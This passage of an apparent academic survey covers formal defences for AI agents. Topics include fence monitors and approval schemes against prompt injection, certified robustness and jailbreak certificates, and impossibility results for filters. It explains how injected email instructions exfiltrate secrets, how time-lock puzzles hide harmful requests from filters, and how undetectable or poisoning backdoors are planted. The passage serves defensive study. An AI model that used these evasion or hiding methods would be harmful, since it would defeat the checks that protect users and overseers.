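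The third choice is what an instruction can do once the model obeys it. It may add a single tool call or run a small program. In some agents, a separate model without tools reads the untrusted text, so the instruction can only make that model give a wrong answer.

### The fence theorem

The monitor in Fenced Summariser is an example of a fence. It keeps a set C of tools that the agent may use and allows a call only if its tool is in C. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor removes a set R of tools:

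C becomes C \ R

Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure under these conditions:

- R contains every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- No later input gives those tools back.
- Each injected instruction adds a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.
- The run ends, or the model cannot go on obeying injected instructions forever.

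The proof uses the fact that the model can follow an injected instruction only after the instruction enters its context. The read that brings it in also removes the tools the model could use to carry it out. The monitor therefore refuses each injected call, and the attacker sees no effect. The reference agent waits during these steps, and every other step is the same for both agents, so the attacker sees exactly what the reference agent would have shown.

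Dongol considers plans that create the fence themselves by withdrawing the sending tool. This is safe only if the plan withdraws the tool before the first untrusted read. If the agent reads an email and then a secret while it still has the tool, an injected call can send the secret. Withdrawing the tool after the email but before the secret is still too late, because the agent may already have private data in memory.

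The theorem also relies on the surrounding software. The monitor must check every call and every untrusted read, and its refusals must have no visible effect. The theorem does not cover tools whose answers depend on the agent's request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. An agent that processes one email after another needs its tools back each time, so Dongol proves a second version in which a fresh session restores them. That session must erase everything the model retains from untrusted text.

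Long-term memory can violate this last requirement. Dongol models the attack on ChatGPT's memory, in which an instruction stored in one conversation leaked messages from later ones. A fence that treated the memory as trusted failed. If the fence treats the memory as untrusted, loading it removes the tools again, and the guarantee holds whatever the memory contains. The drawback is that an agent that loads its memory at the start of a session never has those tools afterwards.

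The condition that each injection adds one call is probably the most restrictive. It implies that the model still does its planned work faithfully after reading a malicious email. In another of Dongol's examples, a model writes a reply based on Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, and the plan then sends it. The model has no tools, but it can copy the notes into the reply. A fence on other tools would not prevent this leak, because sending the reply is already part of the plan. Labels would prevent it, since the reply carries the label of the notes, but they would also stop a reply that leaks nothing, because it carries the same label.

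### Approving a tool or an exact call

Some agents must send messages after reading untrusted email, so a rule that blocks sending would make them useless. They could instead ask the user for approval, and Dongol compares two ways to do this.

In **Tool Approval**, the agent reads an email and Alice approves a reply, which allows the next use of the sending tool. The monitor does not check the message's contents. If the model follows the attacker's instructions after Alice approves but before the plan sends her reply, it can use her approval to send private data. The monitor then blocks her reply because the approval has already been used. The reference agent would never send the private data, so relative security fails.

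In **Call Approval**, Alice approves the exact contents of the message. An injected call succeeds only if it sends the same message, so the attacker receives what Alice wanted to send. Dongol proves that this is secure against every injected use of the sending tool if the attacker cannot observe timing and the model does not obey injected instructions forever. Under these conditions, every approved reply eventually arrives and no other message does.

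An attacker who can observe timing may still learn whether the private data equal Alice's reply. Suppose the injected instruction is to send the private data. If the data differ from the reply, the monitor refuses the call and the reply arrives at the planned time. If they are identical, the injected call succeeds and the message arrives one step early. This leak is small because Alice chooses the reply. Approving exact calls is safer than approving tools, but it requires Alice to read each message carefully.

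### Limits of relative security

A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure. The reference agent runs under the same monitor and becomes just as useless, so the comparison does not show the lost usefulness. As with Villa and colleagues' game, the designer needs a separate test of whether the agent can do its job.

The definition can also miss large leaks. In Dongol's example, the reference agent accepts one guess at a secret and replies whether it is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. For a random four-digit PIN, one guess succeeds 0.01% of the time, whereas the injection always reveals the PIN. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two PINs, some guess would tell them apart. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, requires that the reference attacker's input not depend on the secrets. The agent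 in this example fails the stricter test, and the fence theorem still holds under it.

Restricting an agent can make it lose relative security. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection sends the same secret by fetching a web page. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the designer removes only the sending tool, the reference agent reveals nothing and relative security fails, although the real agent reveals no more than before. Relative security alone therefore does not determine which of two agents is safer.

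Relative security also covers only leaks, so it does not rule out an injection that makes the agent delete Alice's files or pay a false invoice without revealing anything. In practice, a fence would block these calls if it had withdrawn the relevant tools, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The integrity part of LLMbda's theorem covers such actions, as long as the program does not endorse the attacker's data.

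The most serious restriction is that the agent must have a fixed plan. If the model chooses each tool call after reading the results of earlier ones, there is no plan for the reference agent to follow. Most agents probably work this way, though nobody seems to have measured the share. A coding agent, for example, typically runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. Because of this restriction, Dongol even had to simplify some real attacks in order to model them. In a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub, the injected text made the agent collect private data and then publish it. In Dongol's version, the agent has already read the data as part of its plan, and the injection adds only the call that publishes it.

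LLMbda's theorem covers every program in the language, including agents without a fixed plan. But such an agent normally keeps its instructions and everything it reads in one conversation, so all its tool calls carry the label U after it reads the first untrusted document. A sending tool that requires trusted text would always reject these calls, as Garby and colleagues note, so the agent would be secure but unable to send anything.

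## Certified robustness and what it fails to guarantee

Label tracking has to assume that any part of a model's input may affect everything the model writes. Certified robustness instead aims to prove that a model's answer stays the same for every input within a small, fixed distance of a given one. It has had exact definitions and theorems for longer than most other parts of machine-learning security, but these cover few of the attacks that real systems face.

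### Small changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a well-known case in which a little noise added to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon, although a person sees no difference.

To define the attacker, treat an image x as a list of d numbers. The attacker may replace x with any x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Researchers mostly use two distances. The ℓ₂ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. A classifier F is locally robust at x if

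F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attacker may know everything about the model and have unlimited computing power. The limit ε exists because a large enough change would turn the picture into one of something else, which would change the right answer.

Testing a model against known attacks cannot establish this property, and attackers later broke many defences that had passed such tests. A certificate covers every x′ within the distance, no matter how the attacker finds it.

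### Randomised smoothing

In 2019, nobody could prove much about the decisions of a network large enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by proving something about a vote instead:

1. Take any classifier and an image x.
2. Make many copies of x, and add normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
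3. Run the classifier on all the copies. The most common answer is the answer of the "smoothed" classifier.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of the most common answer and an upper bound p_B on the probability of any other.
5. Certify that no change smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If each number in the image runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one number from 0 to 1, or 1,000 numbers by about 0.03 each.

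The proof covers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes. With two classes, an attacker who moves the image a distance r can reduce the original answer's share of the vote to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), but no lower. In the example, this minimum is 63% at r = 1 and 50% at r = 1.16, where the majority may change. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger radius. The noise has a similar role to the noise in differential privacy, which hides the difference between neighbouring data sets. Lecuyer and colleagues had already derived a certificate from the inequalities of differential privacy, but its radii were smaller.

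The theorem holds for any classifier and does not depend on any problem being hard to solve, but it requires noise that the attacker cannot influence. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The classifier that did best at radius 0.5 correctly classified 67% of unaltered images, while the one that did best at radius 3.0 correctly classified only 44%. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies of the image and 110 seconds of computing, and had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

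An attacker who stays inside the radius can still bring the vote close to a tie. If the service takes a limited number of samples, it then cannot tell which answer is winning and has to abstain. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) warns of this kind of attack, which denies the user an answer instead of changing it.

### What robustness costs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how much extra data a robust classifier needs in an artificial problem with two classes. Each class is a cloud of normally distributed points in d dimensions. The centres of the clouds lie on opposite sides of zero, each at a distance of √d from it, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). With a single labelled example, a learner can, with high probability, classify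 99% of new points correctly. If an attacker may change every coordinate by up to a small constant ε, the learner needs about ε²√d examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With too few examples, every learning method has an expected error rate of about one half under attack. Roughly speaking, an image with four times as many pixels would require twice as many examples.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second artificial problem, where each coordinate takes only two values, Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding the coordinates before classifying removed the need for extra examples. But when they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, although it had fitted the attacked training images completely.

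Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, studied robust learning for any data distribution and any attacker, described by the set of inputs that may replace x. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If it is finite, ordinary learning succeeds with enough data by picking the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. The same approach can fail for robust learning. They constructed a class with VC dimension 1 that contains a perfectly robust classifier for the data, yet no learning method restricted to choosing a member of the class can reliably find a robust one. A method that may combine several members works for every class with finite VC dimension, but their bound on the number of examples it needs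 was exponential in that dimension.

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced the number of training examples needed for robust learning to linear growth in the VC dimension. The method draws many random subsamples of the training data, finds a classifier that is robust on each, and takes a majority vote. Each classifier may have weak spots near many new inputs, but these differ between classifiers, so for most inputs no single alteration fools the majority. With n examples and VC dimension v, the error rate under attack is of order v/n. This result assumes that some member of the class is perfectly robust and that the learner has a procedure for finding the most robust member on any training set. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples, only approximates such a procedure. For some classes the vote also needs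 a number of classifiers exponential in v, and Montasser proves that no method relying on the same procedure can avoid this.

The linear bound is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers on d coordinates have a VC dimension of about d, so the general bound already exceeds √d examples. In their artificial problem, ordinary learning happens to need far fewer.

Robustness may also reduce accuracy, however much data there is. In the example of Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and d weak features each equal η times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average reveals the label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 makes the average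 point to the wrong label just as reliably. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

(0.95 / 0.05) · δ = 19δ

so one that is right 99% of the time without an attacker is right at most 19% of the time with one. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% in both cases.

This theorem assumes data for which no classifier is both robust and very accurate. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a robust and very accurate classifier to exist, and blamed current training methods for the loss of accuracy. However, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cautions that a robust classifier may exist even if no one can learn it from the available data. Robustness therefore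 does not always conflict with accuracy, although training methods have not yet eliminated the conflict.

### Attackers who make large changes

All of these results concern an attacker who slightly alters an input that somebody else chose. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to a machine-learning product with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make such precise changes and do not need to keep their changes small. In one attack they describe, somebody makes a self-driving car stop by projecting images of stop signs and pedestrians onto the road ahead, where anybody can see them. Many of the weaknesses they found came from the way ordinary code combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them.

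The email assistant is an even clearer case. The attacker writes the whole malicious email, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

The choice of distance also matters for images. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, show how to convert a certificate for one distance into a certificate for another. If an attacker can change every value in an image, an ℓ₂ radius of R covers changes of only up to R/√d per value, where d is the number of values. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 150,528. The radius of 1.16 from the earlier example covers changes of 0.003 to every value, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Rotating the image by a few degrees can change many values by much more without changing what it shows.

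No measure of distance between texts matches what people mean by similar. "Pay Anna £100" and "Pay Anna £1000" differ by one character, but an assistant should treat them differently. A paraphrase might change every word of a request and still call for the same response. Mangal and colleagues accept that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. Using a second model to judge it would not help, because an attacker could fool both models at once. The researchers defend robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for a model in a security-critical role, which seems right, but this requirement falls far short of a theory of security.

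### Certificates for attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues also object that the software certifies the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. A panda photograph that has been moved well into the region the model calls "gibbon" can get a certificate for "gibbon", so a certificate does not distinguish a clean input from an attacked one. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything would get a certificate for every input. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certified radii can use them to search for successful attacks more efficiently, and that the word "guarantee" may persuade owners to neglect other precautions.

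Mangal and colleagues had published the best reply two years earlier. Suppose a system answers only when it can certify a radius of ε around the input x it receives, and an attacker can move inputs by at most ε. The original input then lies within ε of x, so the certificate covers it too, and the model would have given it the same answer whether or not there was an attack. In the panda example, either the certificate for "gibbon" has a smaller radius than the distance the attacker moved the photograph, or the model already classified the original as a gibbon.

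Cullen and colleagues agree that an attacker with a known limit cannot change a certified answer, but point out that the answer may still be wrong. The security game for encryption has the same gap, so cryptographers add a separate correctness condition. Mangal and colleagues likewise measure the share of test inputs on which a model is both correct and certified. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score badly on this measure. They prove that if inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, accuracy under any attack within ε is at least as high as this share, apart from sampling error.

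The reply succeeds for attackers who stay within the limit. Against them, a certificate is a local form of noninterference, because the attacker's change does not affect the answer. But a system can calculate only its own certified radius, not how far the attacker moved the input. The limit on the attacker therefore remains an assumption, and it is probably false for most deployed systems.

### Certificates for language models

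Smoothing a language model requires a different kind of noise, because a small random number cannot be added to a word. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models, and studies how much certified radius is lost by using fewer. Another method, which needs less computation, limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. But Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that standard attention, the mechanism by which language models relate tokens to one another, has no such limit.

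According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the first formal certificate against jailbreaks was SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its proof assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* weakens this assumption by allowing a small probability that the attack survives such changes. Both proofs still assume something about the attack, whereas a guarantee should cover every attack within the threat model. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences, for example, might still work after several typing errors. The certificate also does not cover attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, which the paper treats as a separate threat that can raise success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

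Other recent proposals include *AdaptDel* (2025), which smooths by deleting random parts of the input; *CluCERT* (2025), which is designed for language models; and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which addresses attackers who can make more than one kind of change.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random tokens of the user's prompt from the model, repeat this many times, and take a majority vote on whether to refuse. They trained Llama-3-8B to cope with the missing tokens. In tests, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. They also report certificates that cover changes to many tokens, but their proof does not support those certificates.

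Let ρ be the probability that a random sample contains none of the tokens the attacker has changed. The attacker may control the vote of every other sample. The proof shows that the original answer is safe if its lead in the vote is larger than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ. If the model sees 70% of the tokens and the attacker changes one, ρ is 0.3. The proof then requires a lead of 1.4, and no lead can be larger than 1. In plain terms, 70% of the samples contain the changed token, so that one token could decide the vote. More generally, no certificate is possible unless ρ is above one half:

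| Share of tokens the model sees | Median number of changed tokens covered, as reported by Cheng and colleagues | Most that the proof could allow | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the model does little better than guessing at the only setting in the table that could cover more than one changed token. The proof also measures distance by counting the positions at which two prompts differ. Inserting one word at the start shifts every later word, so it can count as changing almost the whole prompt.

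The same arithmetic applies to any defence that takes a vote over copies of the input with randomly hidden tokens and makes no further assumptions about the model. Suppose an attacker replaces 20 tokens of a 300-token email with an instruction. More than half of the copies will exclude all 20 only if each copy shows at most nine of the email's tokens, which is too few for an assistant to summarise the email.

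## What the theory of computation rules out

The limit on voting over partly hidden emails applies to one family of defences. Other theorems rule out much larger families, and some show that no efficient program can do a certain job. Researchers have had fifty years to study one such theorem, about operating systems, so it is a useful first example of how much these theorems exclude.

### An undecidable question about permissions

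*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) starts from a table of permissions like Anderson's and adds commands that change it. Each command checks that certain permissions are present and then adds or deletes permissions, rows or columns. A file's owner might use a command to let a colleague read the file, and would want to know whether the colleague could pass that right on. A table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put the right into a cell that lacked it. Owners legitimately grant rights all the time, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted users from the table before checking whether it is safe.

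No algorithm can answer this question for every table and every set of commands. The proof makes the table behave like a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can run any program. Each row represents one cell of the tape, the permissions record the symbols and the machine's current state, and each command performs one step of the program. One particular permission appears only if the program reaches its final state. An algorithm that always decided safety would also decide whether any given program reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

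The theorem still allows proofs that particular systems are safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to grammar ambiguity, which no algorithm can decide for every grammar. Designers of programming languages still routinely prove that their own grammars are unambiguous, using a test that works for most of the grammars they need. For permissions, Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm only for systems in which each command makes a single change, and they considered such systems unrealistic. But according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size.

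Some restrictions help less. If no command can create new rows or columns, an algorithm exists, but it probably needs exponential time. For some fixed sets of commands, no algorithm works on every starting table.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects the main theorem. They also questioned the paper's definition of a leak, which counts a right as leaked if one command deletes it from a cell and another puts it back. They proved that safety is still undecidable under a more natural definition, which counts only rights that were absent from the cell at the start.

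A designer can respond to this theorem by choosing a system for which safety is decidable, but someone who cannot choose the system does not have this option.

### Filters that are much cheaper than the model

Many AI services put a filter in front of the main model. The filter is usually a smaller language model that rejects prompts likely to produce harmful answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that no filter of this kind works for every model. Their theorem has four main premises:

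- **The filter is much cheaper than the model.** If the model takes about t steps per token, the filter takes fewer than about t^ε, where ε is some constant below 1.
- **Time-lock puzzles exist.** These are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time.
- **Innocent prompts vary a great deal,** and the filter has to accept them.
- **Somebody built the model for the purpose.** For any ordinary model M, the proof constructs a modified model M′ that the filter cannot protect.

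The best-known time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its creator multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a number r. To find the solution, a solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder modulo n at each step. Researchers believe that anyone who does not know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors do not help. Squaring r t times raises it to the power 2^t, and the creator can replace this exponent with its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 7 and q = 11, then n is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. Squaring the number 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 16. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the creator gets the same answer from 2⁴ = 16.

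In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker replaces these bits with a puzzle and the harmful request, encrypted so that only the puzzle's solution unlocks it. Both look random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle, including the filter. The filter therefore cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, and must accept both or reject both. M′ recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, and answers the hidden request. If it finds no such request, it answers as M would. The attacker and M′ share no secret, so any user could do this.

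The first premise is more demanding than it sounds. If ε were one half and the model took 10¹² steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than about a million. The theorem does not cover a filter that always takes a hundredth as many steps as its model, because t/100 is larger than t^ε once t is large. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, is far smaller than the leading models, but comparing the sizes of particular models does not show whether the gap is wide enough for the theorem to apply.

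The formal theorem is narrower in other ways too. The hidden request is very short, so in effect it selects an item from a list of harmful requests that M′ already has. If an application offered users a fixed menu of requests, the prompts would vary too little to hide a puzzle. The theorem also assumes that the filter only accepts or rejects prompts, and a filter that reworded every prompt would scramble the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues address rewording in a second theorem, which uses watermarks, hidden marks that show which model wrote a text. This theorem covers only the kinds of rewording that some watermark can survive, and no known watermark survives all of them. Its formal version also assumes that the attacker and M′ share a secret key.

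With a shared key, Ball and colleagues don't need the premise about computing resources for filters that accept or reject. They prove that M′ can then defeat every filter that runs in polynomial time, assuming only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography relies on the existence of these "one-way functions".

### What the filter theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that for every ordinary model and source of prompts, somebody could build a malicious pair to replace them. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald state in *Lecture 18* (2026), notes from an MIT course, that it does not show that any given deployed model is open to attack. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues conceded that the model in the proof might behave in a contrived way.

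They reply that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so one bad model is enough to rule a filter out. This is right for a regulator or customer who distrusts the developer. A developer who trained a model honestly is in a better position because the filter only has to work for that model, just as the designer of an operating system can choose a decidable set of permissions. In small experiments, Ball and colleagues got many known jailbreaks past two real filters. However, one filter was larger than two of the three models, so the premise that a filter uses less computation than the model cannot explain all of those failures.

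Gluch and colleagues explain why a stronger filter is not an easy solution. If a filter as capable as the model were trustworthy, it could replace the model. Otherwise, the service's owners would have the same problem with the filter as with the model.

Ball and colleagues also conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, but the theorem is too narrow to support this. It limits one kind of defence, a filter that has to recognise harmful prompts for a model it cannot inspect. A reference monitor that blocks all messages to strangers takes almost no computation to run, and it would work just as well if the model were M′.

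### Harm that the filter cannot recognise

An output filter reads the model's answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about output filters. This one holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it also assumes that neither the model nor the filter can compute how harmful an answer is. They accept that a filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind harm that appears later, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain groups of customers.

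The proof changes both the model, M, and the measure of harm. The new model, M′, hides puzzles in its answers. The new measure, H′, solves any puzzle in an answer and rates the answer by the request hidden inside. The puzzles are so hard that no efficient filter can tell M′'s answers from M's.

Villa and colleagues object that M′ and H′ communicate through a covert channel, and that H′ must be able to solve a problem that the filter cannot. They add that such a model contradicts their own notion of completeness, since its answers are unacceptable by the standard of H′. This does not refute the theorem, because Ball and colleagues never assume that M′ works properly. But the objection does point to a limit of the theorem, which rules out nothing when harm has a fixed definition that a program can check, such as the appearance of a stored password.

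H′ can be read more naturally than Villa and colleagues allow. Ball and colleagues note that the puzzles could be easier, as long as the filter still doesn't have time to solve them. H′ could then describe a person who receives an innocent-looking answer and spends a day decoding it. This harm is ordinary, but the filter would have to delay every answer to detect it.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

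Ball and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to a model's weights, but an earlier result casts doubt on whether that would always be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company has a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

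A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the person checking the model can see.

In the first, the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. The company can add a backdoor to any model with digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. But a bank that could read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures.

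In the second result, the bank sees everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The altered numbers look random but contain a hidden pattern. Detecting it would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie modern encryption. This backdoor is easier for others to exploit, because anyone who compares one triggered input with its original learns the key.

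So far the second result covers only small classes of networks, with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. Large models start from random weights but then go through long training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The bank could prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a proof that the company used them correctly. This works if the company provides only computing power, but not if the company also chooses the training method.

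If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a model, no efficient test of the finished model can certify that it is robust. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust models, and someone plants such a backdoor in one of them. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the original, even though a slight change to any input can alter the backdoored model's answer.

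### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may be able to defend against a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input, cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. Training the model a little further is a less reliable defence, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size that the usual training method never changes.

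In 2025 Goldwasser and other researchers found a way to remove some backdoors completely, by using known structure in the correct answers. A simple case shows the principle. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits and the correct answer f(x) is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For any string r,

f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

where ⊕ adds bits and discards any carry. To evaluate a suspicious input x, the bank picks r at random, asks the model about x ⊕ r and about r, and combines the two answers. Each question on its own is a uniformly random string, so the attacker's trigger in x has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of all strings, the combined answer is right at least 98% of the time, and the bank can repeat the process and take a majority vote. This works whether or not there is a backdoor. It would not work for a loan model unless the correct decisions followed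 some similarly regular rule, and nobody knows such a rule for most of what language models do.

### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can only contribute training data is in a weaker position than the company in the bank example. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for any defender to learn this way.

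Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. The first kind depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models, trained on the same amount of data, scored 85% to 93%. The second kind combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, in a form that cryptographers consider hard to learn. On this kind, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had fitted most of their training examples.

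The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers. If the trigger is a rare phrase, the defender may never see an example, and Kaneko does not claim to solve that problem. The theorem also does not cover attackers who can set the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as the company does in the bank example.

### A watermark, a defence or an attack

Some of these results fit a broader pattern. Gluch and other researchers proved that every learning task allows at least one of a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack. A watermark here lets a model's owner produce ordinary-looking inputs on which a stolen copy will make mistakes, so that the owner can recognise the copy. A defence is a way to train a model to either answer such inputs correctly or flag them. A transferable attack produces ordinary-looking inputs that fool every efficient model,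 including models the attacker has never seen.

Watermarks and defences conflict because the owner's special inputs are adversarial examples for the thief. A thief with a good defence could answer them correctly or flag them, and the watermark would fail. A task can also have neither a watermark nor a defence. One such task, constructed using cryptography, has a transferable attack, so the third possibility is necessary.

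The theorem does not determine which of the three a practical task has. Defences exist for some broad classes of task. Gluch and colleagues describe one that abstains, answering "I don't know", whenever two classifiers that both fit the training data disagree about an input. If one of the classifiers under consideration is always right, an attacker can make this defence abstain but cannot make it give a wrong answer. Keeping abstentions rare is harder, because in some classes there are two such classifiers that disagree about almost any new input.

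### Whom hard problems protect

Hard problems protect the defender in encryption, as in Goldwasser and Micali's proof, but they protect the attacker in the theorems about filters and backdoors. Ball and colleagues show that a successful filter could be used to solve time-lock puzzles faster than is assumed possible, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that a successful backdoor detector could be used to solve lattice problems quickly. Anyone whose encryption relies on these problems being hard therefore has reason to believe the negative results as well.

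Computational hardness helps whichever party has the advantage in secrets or computing time. In encryption, the defender holds the secret key, but with a backdoor, the attacker creates the key and the auditor lacks it. With a time-lock puzzle, the model has more computing time than the filter. A defender might benefit from hardness again by taking over the attacker's role, choosing the data format and keeping the key.

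As Goldwasser and colleagues explain, Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used digital signatures in 2019 to build classifiers that are "computationally robust", meaning that adversarial examples may exist but no efficient attacker can find them. Suppose that every genuine input comes with a signature from a trusted source, and that the classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who alters the input then has to forge a signature. Unlike ordinary certified robustness, this approach assumes the attacker has limited computing power, and it can protect against large changes to the input.

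The drawback is that somebody trustworthy has to sign the inputs. A bank could require signatures on records from its own branches, but the email assistant could not require them because it has to read messages from strangers.

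## Whether a language model can keep instructions apart from data

The email assistant has to read messages from strangers, so its owner wants a model that can use the information in them without following any instructions they contain. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), security researcher Ariel Fogel calls prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, because a model processes everything it reads as one sequence of tokens.

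Developers could change parts of that architecture to mark untrusted text. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. In a standard model, a token has the same embedding whether the user or an attacker wrote it. The model then passes the embeddings through many layers of attention heads. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give each earlier token and mixes in their information accordingly. Developers can add the marks at either step, but training still determines how the model responds to them.

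### Measuring separation

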